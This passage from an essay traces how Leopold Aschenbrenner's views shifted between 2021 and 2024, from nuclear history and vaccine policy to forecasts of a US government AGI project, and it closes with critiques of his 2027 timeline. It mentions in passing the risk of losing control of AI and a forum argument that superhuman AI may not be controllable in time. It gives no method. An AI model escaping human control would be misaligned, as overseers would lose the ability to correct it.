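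He also kept returning to nuclear history. He recommended Daniel Ellsberg's book about planning for nuclear war to Yeoh and in his reply to Cowen, and both times mentioned that his parents came from opposite sides of divided Germany. In 2021 he used this history to explain why he took nuclear war so seriously, and by 2023 he was using it to show what losing control of AI might be like. *V. Parting Thoughts*, which closes the 2024 series, opens with the physicist James Chadwick remembering when he realised that an atomic bomb was inevitable.

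He preferred technical solutions in both 2021 and 2023. He told Yeoh that vaccines had done more than social distancing to defeat Covid, and two years later he proposed an alignment programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop those vaccines quickly.

His attitude to grand plans changed most. In 2021 he warned against confident schemes for the long-run future and wanted a more patient longtermism. By 2024 he expected the American government to have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence (Aschenbrenner, 2024). Only a year earlier he had favoured self-regulation by AI companies and thought that private money could pay for the alignment effort. He had already begun to adapt his view of history in his reply to Cowen, whom he accused of not looking far enough back. He pointed out that history also includes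 the industrial revolution and the disappearance of the Neanderthals.

Those precedents show that drastic change can happen, but not when. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the 2027 forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The forum post *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* raises a different problem, which would remain even if the forecast is right. It argues that researchers are so unlikely to learn how to control vastly superhuman AI in time that no plan should depend on their success.
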